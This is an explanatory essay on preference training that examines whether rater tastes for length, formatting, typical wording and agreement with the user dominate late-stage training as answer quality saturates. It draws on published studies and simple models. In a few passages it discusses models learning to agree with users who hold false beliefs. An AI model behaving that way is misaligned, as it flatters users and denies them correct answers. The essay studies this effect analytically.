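# Why secondary rater preferences may dominate late-stage preference training as answer quality saturates

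## How preference training works and what the hypothesis says

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a language model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. In earlier stages, the model learns to predict text (pretraining) and to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In preference training, developers show a rater two answers to the same request, record which one the rater prefers, and adjust the model to produce more answers like it. The rater may be a person or another model used in place of one. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

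Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. One answer explains in a single sentence that air scatters the short wavelengths of sunlight much more than the long ones, so blue light reaches the eye from all over the sky. The other opens with "Great question!", puts the same explanation under a heading, splits it into bullet points with the key terms in bold, and closes with a summary under a second heading. Both are correct, and neither leaves out anything the user wanted. The rater has to pick one based on something other than correctness, and the dataset will show only which answer won. The hypothesis is that choices like this one make up a growing share of the comparisons as models get better, and that late rounds of training then mostly change how the model's answers look and sound.

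### From comparisons to a score

Teams collect comparisons in different ways, and the differences matter most for near-ties, pairs of answers almost equal in quality. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's early models and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. They left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the crowdworkers' intuition. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) also made raters of Meta's chat models choose, but asked them to grade how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, using an interface that encouraged them to mark ties.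 The researchers dropped the tied pairs before training.

A recorded preference is a relative judgment. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" answer was only judged better than the alternative shown with it. Both answers may have been correct, or both may have been wrong.

To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend on the difference between the two scores:

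$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If the two scores are equal, raters pick each answer half the time. If the scores differ by 0.5, raters pick the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time, and if they differ by 3, raters pick it 95% of the time.

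Nobody can observe these scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. They typically take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Training then minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\phi$ denotes the reward model's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

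The single number has to reflect everything that influenced the rater. In *Lecture 8* of a course built on the textbook, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface. The basic loss also treats a choice between a right and a wrong answer the same way as a choice between two layouts. Bai and colleagues gave every comparison they kept the same weight. Touvron and colleagues made some use of the graded ratings by adding a margin to the loss, which pushes scores further apart for pairs that raters found clearly different than for pairs they found similar.

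### From the score to the model

The language model in training is called the policy, written $\pi$: for each prompt, it is a probability distribution over possible answers. Developers adjust it to earn a high reward without moving too far from a starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

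The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's distribution over answers differs from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers drawn from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

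This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again add up to one. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*.

The sky example shows what β does. Suppose the reference policy gives only those two answers, each half the time, and raters prefer the long one by 62 to 38, a score difference of 0.5. With β at 1, the optimal policy gives the long answer 62% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1, it gives the long answer 99% of the time, so a mild rater preference produces nearly uniform behavior. These figures are only illustrative, because real training runs usually stop well short of the optimum and the effect of a given β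 depends on the reward scale. Still, the penalty can be very light in practice: Bai and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.

Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools have no penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Many current recipes also take their reward from an automatic check, such as a test that a program passes or fails. This training involves no rater, so the hypothesis does not apply to it directly. Developers still use preference training for requests where no such check exists.

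Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a shortcut to the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the optimal policy for the reward instead. The reward of an answer then equals $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, or $\hat r(x,y)$ for short, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and developers can train the policy on the comparisons directly:

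$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The reward is implicit in how far the policy has moved from its reference, so there is no separate reward model. Each comparison affects the policy in proportion to how badly the implicit reward orders the pair. A pair ordered correctly with a reward difference of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, while a pair with equal rewards has a weight of 0.5. Comparisons the policy has already learned therefore have little effect on further training, while near-ties continue to influence it.

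Both routes depend on where the answers come from. On-policy sampling means drawing them from the current version of the model, though Lambert notes that practitioners also use the term loosely for answers from the same family of models. Current answers are useful because a reward model fitted to an earlier version's answers can score newer ones inaccurately. Touvron and colleagues therefore gathered new comparisons from the newest Llama 2 chat model before each round of tuning. They also drew the two answers in a pair from different model variants to keep them from being too alike.

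Iterated preference training repeats this cycle. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) formalizes one round as drawing a batch of prompts, sampling two answers to each from the current policies, obtaining a preference for each pair, and using the accumulated comparisons to produce the next policies. Bai and colleagues ran rounds about once a week, mixing new comparisons with old ones and training a fresh reward model and policy each time. Few groups can afford fresh human judgments at that pace. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), Dong, Xiong and colleagues instead trained a preference model on public datasets and used it in place of human raters in every round, so any preferences it had learned from those datasets applied throughout.

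### Primary quality and secondary preferences

Primary quality is what the comparison is meant to measure, chiefly whether the answer is correct and useful. A secondary preference is a rater's systematic liking for something else, such as length, lists, warmth, familiar wording or agreement with the user's opinion. The annotation rules in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) make nearly the same distinction. Annotators must put correctness first and may consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the answers are otherwise tied. They may also declare a tie.

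Most instructions don't separate primary quality from secondary preferences so neatly, and for good reason. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reproduces the guidelines that OpenAI gave its raters for final evaluations, which include "writing in clear language" and not giving "overly long or rambling answers" as examples of helpfulness. Under those guidelines, a rater who prefers the one-sentence answer about the sky because it is short is judging primary quality. Correct answers can also differ in ways that experts care about. For *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), annotators compared mathematical solutions along five dimensions, including conciseness.

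Lambert goes further in an appendix to the textbook, arguing that style is "intertwined with what the information is" and that a model that is more fun to use delivers real value. The dispute also affects public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an earlier study adjusted one such ranking for length and formatting, which changed the order of the models. The change did not show whether presentation had misled the voters or improved the answers.

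Whether a feature is secondary depends on the request. Headings help a reader find step 14 of a repair guide but do nothing for a one-sentence answer. A better test than a fixed list of features is whether raters still like a feature when it doesn't help with the request. This test is hard to apply because someone has to judge what helps, and developers hired the raters to make that judgment. It is easiest to apply to agreement with the user, since a user's false belief can be checked against the facts, and much harder to apply to length and layout.

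### Four claims in one hypothesis

Quality saturation is the state in which sampled answers to the same prompt hardly differ in primary quality. The hypothesis concerns what happens as training approaches that state, and people who discuss it tend to run together four claims about secondary preferences:

- (a) They decide more of the comparisons. A secondary preference decides a comparison when the rater would have chosen differently, or had no preference, without it.
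- (b) They gain weight in the learned reward, so that the same extra heading or compliment adds more to an answer's score than before.
- (c) They account for more of the policy's movement, meaning that more of the change in the model's answers is change in length, layout, tone or agreement.
- (d) They make the model worse.

Secondary preferences can decide more comparisons without gaining any weight in the reward. Suppose that raters score answers by quality and add half a point for the longer one. When the shorter answer is better by 3 points, the bonus hardly matters: the longer, worse answer wins 8% of the time instead of 5%. When quality is equal, the same half point lifts the longer answer from 50% to 62%. Length now decides many more comparisons, yet it is worth half a point in both cases, and a reward model that estimated the bonus correctly at the start has nothing to revise. Filtering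 can have a similar effect. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the rater had expressed only the weakest degree of preference, which probably removed many near-ties before the reward model saw them. (A rater can feel strongly about bullet points, so the filter would not catch everything.)

A heavier weight in the reward may not change the policy either. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. If all the answers a model gives to some prompt already open with a compliment, a larger bonus for compliments raises their scores equally and doesn't change which ones training favors. A large β also keeps the policy close to its reference whatever the reward favors. Conversely, if quality no longer varies among the sampled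 answers, length can account for most of the change in the policy even if its weight stays the same, so the hypothesis does not require claim (b).

Changes driven by secondary preferences may also leave the model no worse, or improve it. A model whose answers are already correct improves if it learns to lay them out more clearly, and in Lambert's view it also improves if it merely becomes more pleasant to use. The amount of harm depends on the preference and what it displaces. An unneeded heading wastes a second or two of the reader's time, but if the model agrees with a user who is wrong, the user doesn't get a correct answer, and the "secondary" preference has lowered primary quality.

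Under the hypothesis, as models improve, two answers to the same prompt differ less in primary quality. Raters still have to choose, so they base more of their choices on length, layout, tone and agreement. The reward model is fitted to those choices and gives higher scores to answers with the favored features. If the policy's answers vary in style but hardly in correctness, optimization then raises the score mostly by changing style. Developers sample the next round of answers from the shifted model, and the same rater preferences shift it further unless something in the new comparisons counteracts them. Over enough rounds, answers would become longer, more formatted and more agreeable, which users of released models have complained about.

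## Whether quality gaps narrow, and what follows for the comparisons

Developers rarely measure directly whether quality gaps between answers narrow as a model improves, but some have recorded how strongly their raters preferred one answer over the other and how well a reward model predicted their choices.

### What training projects recorded

The most direct evidence comes from Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Over time, raters marked a larger share of pairs "negligibly better / unsure" and a smaller share "significantly better". The researchers attributed this to replacing the models that supplied the answers with better ones, until raters found it hard to choose between "two equally high-quality responses".

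The ratings alone can't confirm that explanation, because other things changed over the same weeks. Meta brought in more annotators, the average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens (word pieces), and the annotators moved, as instructed, from simple prompts to harder ones. Harder prompts should have widened the gaps wherever one answer succeeded and the other failed, which makes the trend more striking. But long answers to hard questions are harder to judge, so some "unsure" ratings may reflect that difficulty rather than equally good answers.

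The ratings also reflect everything the rater noticed, not just quality. A rater who loves bullet points could mark a bulleted answer "significantly better" than an equally correct paragraph. The growing share of "unsure" ratings therefore suggests that any remaining differences in style were too small, or mattered too little to raters, to keep their preferences strong. In a separate evaluation against ChatGPT, however, Touvron and colleagues noticed that annotators preferred Llama 2's answer for its style on some factual questions that both models had answered correctly.

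Anthropic's 2022 project provides similar evidence. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on three sets of comparisons held out from its training. It predicted 74% of the crowdworkers' choices between answers from the earliest models, 70% between answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% between answers from the models they updated weekly. They took the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart.

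They found a similar decline when they looked only at pairs in which both answers scored highly, and named three causes that the result does not separate. Only one is a narrower quality gap, since two excellent answers have similar scores. The other two are that telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability and that the dataset holds few excellent answers to learn from.

To test whether the later comparisons were useful, Bai and colleagues also trained two models with identical settings, one on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest source and the other on the same number split evenly among the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model, so the later comparisons still carried useful information. The experiment can't show whether that information concerned quality or style, because the crowdworkers who judged the models probably shared the tastes of those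 who had supplied the comparisons.

Batch-by-batch ratings like Meta's are scarce for newer projects, but *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly retraining chat models in production, gives related figures. Its reward models predicted about 55–60% of the choices in later batches of "static" chat comparisons and 50–55% in later "interactive" ones. Accuracy was this close to chance partly because the answers were unfamiliar to the reward models, since those trained on the newer batches did substantially better on them. The later answers may also have been nearly tied.

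### Ties in public arenas

If answers were converging, voters on public comparison sites might declare more ties. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of these sites, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that visitors became harder to please as models in general improved. It analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the tie rate stayed level while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise remained after controlling for prompt type, prompt difficulty and changes to the site, and it appeared even within the votes of the same visitor.

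Since these pairs were fixed, the level tie rate doesn't show whether newer models tie more often with each other. The study matters to the hypothesis for a different reason: rising standards work against saturation. An average model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Voters also didn't lose their ability to rank. Throughout 2024 they picked the stronger of two unchanged models in about two-thirds of the votes that named a winner. If raters in training behave similarly, an answer that satisfies them in one round may not satisfy them in a later one, and differences in quality they once overlooked could start to count again. (So could differences in style. The voting log contains no text, so it can't show what the voters found lacking.)

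A tie is also weaker evidence of equality than it looks. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three arena datasets in which roughly 30–40% of votes were draws. That figure probably includes "both are bad" votes, since Chen and colleagues count 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad" in their log. A language model graded 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference.

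This is roughly the condition the hypothesis requires, but it holds only for some prompts. Both models answer an easy factual question correctly, and many voters see no reason to prefer either answer. The same two models can be far from saturated on other questions.

Ties tend to be more common between models with close head-to-head records. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a median tie rate of 11.4% across Arena model pairs with many votes, but 21.1% among pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. However, an even record doesn't mean that two models' answers are nearly tied, because each model may win half of the prompts outright.

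### Why gaps can stay wide

The same point applies to two answers from one model. Suppose the model answers a given prompt correctly with probability $p$, independently each time. The probability that exactly one of two sampled answers is correct is then $2p(1-p)$. This is 2% when $p$ is 0.99, 18% when $p$ is 0.9, and 50%, its maximum, when $p$ is 0.5. Gaps in correctness therefore narrow only if developers keep using prompts that the model has learned to answer reliably.

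Meta tried to prevent that with Llama 3. Over six rounds of training, each with new preference annotations, the team made the prompts more complex as the model improved, focusing on areas where it lagged. It also took the two answers in each pair from different models, which could differ in training data and in strengths such as coding. If one model solves a prompt 90% of the time and the other 50%, exactly one answer is correct in half of the pairs, compared with 18% when both answers come from the better model. Annotators could also edit their chosen answer to improve it, which gave some prompts a third answer meant to be better than the other two. Meta also left the closest pairs out of training.

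A drawback of pairing different models is that their answers, which differ more in correctness, are also likely to differ more in wording and layout. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that answers from versions of the same Arena model were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations closer in wording than answers from the average pair of models. A developer who pairs a strong model with a very different one may get both a clearer quality signal and a clearer style signal.

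Checkable tasks don't guarantee a clear verdict either. Lee also examined BigCodeArena, a site where voters can run the programs that two models have written. In 41% of the model pairs there, neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes, compared with 17.6% on Chatbot Arena. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the vote thresholds for including a pair differed, but running the code evidently didn't always produce a clear winner. Lee suggests this is because people also care about readability, efficiency and how the program looks.

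### True and apparent saturation

Saturation may be only apparent, with answers still differing in quality in ways raters can't detect. True and apparent saturation both lead raters to answer "unsure", but the consequences are very different. If two proofs are both correct, choosing the better-formatted one loses no correctness. If one contains an error that the rater misses, choosing by format will reward the error about half the time, and more often if flawed proofs tend to be more polished.

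Apparent saturation certainly occurs. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and report that the workers often preferred answers with broken links. Anyone can discover a broken link with one click, so the workers must have missed subtler errors too.

An experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, shows that raters with better tools can notice some of the differences in quality they would otherwise miss. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of comparisons. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also received model-generated notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain. For the third, they could use search engines and leading language models as well. The notes raised the resulting reward model's score by 1.1 points, and the full set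 of tools raised it by 3.2 points. However, annotators who consult a language model may pick up its preferences as well as facts.

To measure how much saturation is only apparent, developers could recheck the pairs that raters marked "unsure" with stronger methods, such as specialists with time and tools, reference answers, or tests that run the code. If one answer in a pair often turns out to be wrong, the saturation was only apparent. The Llama 2 ratings and the Anthropic accuracies were reported without such a check, so they are compatible with both real and apparent saturation.

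By Lee's formula, it takes about $2.63/\delta^2$ decisive votes to have a 90% chance of detecting a preference that lies $\delta$ away from an even split. A model that wins 56% of the time needs roughly 730. Many comparisons between models are therefore inconclusive because they have too few votes, not because the models are equal. But more votes from the same kind of rater will reveal only differences that such raters can perceive, and a consistent 56% might reflect a shared preference for headings rather than better answers.

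### How a smaller gap changes the choices

A simple model shows how far raters' choices would shift toward style if quality gaps narrowed and nothing else changed. For a pair of answers, let $q$ be the difference in quality and $s$ the difference in style, scaled by the weight the rater gives to style so that both are in the same units. Assume that across pairs, $q$ and $s$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_s$. The rater picks the first answer whenever $q + s$ is positive.

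Style reverses the quality verdict when $q$ and $q+s$ have opposite signs, that is, when the style difference points the other way and is larger. Two such variables with correlation $\rho$ have opposite signs with probability $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1\pi\arcsin\rho$. The correlation between $q$ and $q+s$ is $\sigma_q/\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_s^2}$, which gives:

$$P(\text{style reverses quality}) = \frac12 - \frac1\pi \arcsin\!\left(\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_s^2}}\right)$$

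Style reverses about 10% of verdicts when quality differences are typically three times as large as weighted style differences, 25% when the two are equal, and 41% when quality differences are only 0.3 times as large. The rater's weight on style is the same in all three cases, so the increase in reversals reflects claim (a) of the hypothesis without claim (b).

The share of reversals depends only on the ratio of the spread in quality to the spread in style, so it stays the same if training makes a model's answers more uniform in both at the same rate. The hypothesis holds only if quality differences shrink faster than style differences. That is plausible for prompts with a definite answer, where responses can still vary in length once they are all correct. It is less obvious for an essay or a plan, where quality has no clear ceiling.

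The same formula applies to apparent saturation. Suppose that real quality differences are three times as large as style differences, but the rater perceives only a tenth of each quality difference. The rater then chooses as if the ratio of quality to style differences were 0.3, and 41% of the choices go against quality. These mistakes matter little under true saturation, where the quality differences are tiny, but under apparent saturation the differences can still be large.

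The 25% reversal rate for equal spreads assumes that quality and style are independent. If better answers also tend to have the favored style, with a correlation of 0.5, the rate falls to 17%. With a correlation of −0.5, it rises to 33%. A negative correlation could arise when users hold false beliefs and raters like agreement, because the more agreeable answer is then the worse one.

### Near-ties may yield more noise than style

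Real raters are also inconsistent. They misread, lose patience, or would simply choose differently on another day. To include this, add a third independent term to the rater's impression, as large as the weighted style difference. The choice then depends on $q+s+e$, where the noise $e$ has standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and the chance that it agrees with style is:

$$P(\text{choice agrees with style}) = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\!\left(\frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+2\sigma_s^2}}\right)$$

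| Ratio σq/σs | Choices that agree with quality | Choices that agree with style |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 60% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 74% |
| 0 (no quality difference) | 50% | 75% |

Even when the quality gap is zero, the choice agrees with style no more than 75% of the time. As the ratio falls from 1 to 0, agreement with quality drops by 20 points, but agreement with style rises by only about 5. Much of the information about quality that near-ties lose is replaced by noise, so a late dataset may reflect raters' indecision more than their tastes.

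The noise does seem substantial. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 judgments without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". For comparison, under the model above, a rater facing answers of equal quality would repeat their choice 67% of the time.

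The samples are so small that the difference between 73.9% and 58.6% could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat the choice, so random answering would score below 50%. On the other hand, the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, and people would probably be less consistent on true near-ties.

Agreement between people is modest too. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The helpfulness reward model of Touvron and colleagues predicted 80.7% of the choices that raters marked "significantly better", but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure". If a shared taste for length or lists had decided the "unsure" choices, the reward model should have been able to learn it and predict them better. Such a taste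 could still decide other comparisons between answers of similar quality, because raters choose "unsure" when nothing stands out, including style. When two equally correct answers had very different layouts, raters may have marked one "slightly better" or "better" instead.

There is also some evidence that noise shrinks when the two answers are alike. Bakshi and colleagues found that versions of one model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. But when voters picked a winner between two versions, the odds were more lopsided than the models' overall scores implied, with log-odds 1.37 times as large. One explanation from choice theory is that whatever the rater likes or dislikes about both answers cancels out, so the comparison rests on the few details that differ. On that explanation, the factor of 1.37 means about a quarter less noise, which would raise the 75% ceiling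 in the table to about 80%.

Two samples from the same model are even closer, so the choice between them might be less random than the simple model suggests. Because Arena scores whole models across many prompts, Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that their result extends to reward models. Their result also doesn't identify which details decide such votes, and these could involve correctness as easily as style.

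### What a tie option changes, and which tastes survive pooling

Developers can let raters declare a tie instead of forcing a choice, but the effect depends on how raters use the option. In Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which Bakshi and colleagues use, a score difference $d$ gives the two answers winning chances proportional to $e^{d/2}$ and $e^{-d/2}$, and a tie has a chance proportional to a constant $\nu$. Among the votes that aren't ties, the odds between the two answers are still $e^d$. If two answers are equally correct, raters lean toward the longer one by half a point, and $\nu$ is 1, then about a third of the votes are ties. This reduces the number of style-driven choices, but the remaining votes still favor the longer answer by 62 to 38.

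A tie option can even make the remaining comparisons agree with style more often. Suppose raters declare a tie whenever their overall impressions of the two answers are nearly equal. In the noisy model with no quality difference, removing the closest half of the pairs raises agreement with style among the rest from 75% to 87.5%. This removes pairs in which style and noise were both small or canceled each other, while pairs with a conspicuous difference in style remain. A tie option keeps style out of the data only if raters declare a tie whenever the answers are equal in quality, even if they strongly prefer the style of one.

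The effect of pooling many raters' choices depends on whether the raters share the same tastes. Suppose that half of the raters add half a point for the longer answer and the other half add the same for the shorter one. Between equally good answers, the first group picks the longer one 62% of the time and the second group 38%, so the pooled choices split evenly. Style has influenced every rater, but the result looks like noise, and a reward model without information about who made each choice finds no overall preference for length. The preferences cancel only if both groups judge the same kinds of prompts. If the raters who like long answers mostly handle coding questions, the pooled data will favor long answers to coding questions.

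Random errors average out over thousands of comparisons, but a taste that all the raters share does not. A steady 62–38 lean remains 62–38 however many choices developers collect. Opposing tastes partly cancel. If 70% of the raters favor the longer answer by half a point and 30% favor the shorter one by as much, the longer answer wins 55% of the pooled choices.

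## What raters choose by when answers are about equally good

The simple model of a noisy rater assumes that raters choose by style when quality is equal. Real people might instead choose at random or look harder for a remaining difference in quality. Psychologists studied such choices long before language models existed.

### How people choose between options of equal value

Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, found evidence against the common assumption in theories of choice that people who value two options equally pick between them at random. In his first experiment, 41 students read about two baseball players, described only by batting average and home runs, with one of the four numbers missing. Each student filled in the number that would make the players equally valuable. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, the students ranked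 the same two players among others. If they had chosen at random, about 10 of the 41 would have put the player with the better batting average ahead both times. Instead, 22 did, and only 6 put the player with more home runs ahead both times.

In the second experiment, 101 students equated ten pairs of options, including car tires, routes to work and applicants for a secretarial job, and then chose between them. On average, 78% chose the option that was better on the attribute they rated as more important. The figure ranged from 64% for a pair of athletes to 88% for a pair of gift packages. A week later, 80% of the students made the same choice.

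The students may have matched the options badly, so Slovic also ran a version without any matching. He told 11 office workers that one typist's advantage in quality exactly offset another's advantage in speed, and 10 of them chose the typist with better quality. One explained that people who read a document see its quality but not how fast someone typed it. Slovic concluded that people settle such choices with a rule they can easily justify, to themselves and to others.

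In an experiment with real payoffs, nine smokers differed in how they chose between bundles of cigarettes and money that they had earlier valued equally. Five reliably took the bundle with more money, one reliably took the one with more cigarettes, and one said afterwards that he had chosen at random.

This result partly contradicts the hypothesis about preference training. Suppose a rater values two answers equally overall because one is slightly more accurate and the other is much better laid out. The Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split. Raters who behave like Slovic's students and think accuracy matters more than layout would choose the more accurate answer nearly 80% of the time, so near-ties of this kind would give correctness extra influence.

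Quality saturation produces a different kind of tie. The two explanations of why the sky is blue are equally correct, so a rater can't choose between them on correctness. Slovic's experiments don't cover this case, because one option in each pair was always better on the more important attribute, but a theory he drew on, Tversky's "elimination by aspects", does. The chooser picks an attribute, with important ones more likely to come up, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. An attribute that both options share eliminates neither, so the chooser moves on to another. If both answers are correct, the rater has to choose on some other basis, and "this one is better organized" is an easy reason to give.

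Some attributes are also easier to compare than others. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked people which of two students would earn better college grades. Both students had a score on one shared dimension, such as English skills, and each also had a score on a dimension where the other had none. People gave the shared dimension more weight, and warning them against this didn't reduce the effect. Slovic and MacPhillamy suggested that comparing two values on the same dimension takes less mental effort.

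Length is a shared dimension in this sense because a rater can see at a glance which answer is longer. Correctness often isn't, because the answers make different claims that the rater has to check separately. If the result carries over from student profiles to long texts, raters may give length more weight than they intend, and telling them to ignore it may not help much. The effect doesn't require a tie, but it would be most harmful under apparent saturation.

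### Equal correctness ratings in HelpSteer

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly testing how raters choose between equally good answers, in *Verbalized Sampling*. They suspected that raters prefer typical text, meaning text that is familiar and predictable. Psychology offers several reasons to expect this, including that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They measured typicality by the probability that a base model, one that has had only pretraining, gives to an answer.

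Their data came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored individual answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness, among other things, on five-point scales. The researchers paired up answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness score, which gave them 6,874 pairs. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict which answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness score:

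$$P(y_1 \text{ scores higher than } y_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\bar\ell_1 - \bar\ell_2)\big)$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens under the base model, and $\alpha$ is the weight of typicality, which would be zero if typicality made no difference. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so these results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

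Typicality has a moderate effect on raters' scores. When one answer is more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher score rise by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. This raises an even chance to 59% or 60%. If the typicality differences are roughly normally distributed, the more typical answer gets the higher score in about 57% of these pairs. Typicality therefore explains only a small part of the raters' choices, and noise, other tastes and remaining differences in quality account for the rest.

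Two answers with the same correctness score on a five-point scale can still differ in accuracy. A large base model has learned many facts and may assign the more accurate answer a higher probability, in which case some of $\alpha$ reflects correctness. The answers can also differ in completeness and clarity, which are part of both helpfulness and primary quality. A garbled sentence, for example, has a low probability and also makes an answer worse.

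Length is another possible confounder. Language models usually predict the later parts of a text more accurately, so longer answers tend to have a higher average log-probability. The regression on the equally correct pairs has only one predictor and doesn't control for length, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for longer answers.

Matching answers on their correctness scores could also make the bias look smaller than it is. If familiar wording makes a claim seem truer, it may already have raised an answer's score. The HelpSteer raters also scored answers instead of choosing between two. Slovic thought that the need to justify oneself particularly affects choices, so the weight could differ in ordinary preference data.

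*Verbalized Sampling* also measured how often five base models gave the higher probability to the preferred answer in four preference datasets, some labeled by people and some by models. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. This check doesn't hold quality equal, so it adds little to the HelpSteer result beyond showing that the association between probability and preference is common. The paper then derives that a preference for typical text narrows the range of answers a trained model gives.

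### Length and formatting

Preferred answers tend to be longer and more heavily formatted. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared chosen and rejected answers in several datasets. In 49,865 votes by Chatbot Arena visitors, the chosen answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In 169,927 comparisons judged by GPT-4 for the AlpacaEval benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239 words.

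These comparisons don't hold quality equal. Stronger models may write longer answers with more headings and also be right more often, in which case the winning answers would be longer even if nobody cared about length. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test with model judges. For each of six features, they took 200 answers that had the feature and made a version of each without it. They counted how often a judge preferred the original, treating ties as half a win. A judge with no preference for the feature would score 50%.

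| Feature | Arena voters: chosen / rejected answers with the feature | GPT-4 on AlpacaEval: chosen / rejected answers with the feature | GPT-4 Turbo: wins for the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 75.8% |
| Emojis | 0.7% / 0.6% | 2.0% / 1.4% | 86.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 80.5% |
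| Links | 1.2% / 1.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% | 87.3% |
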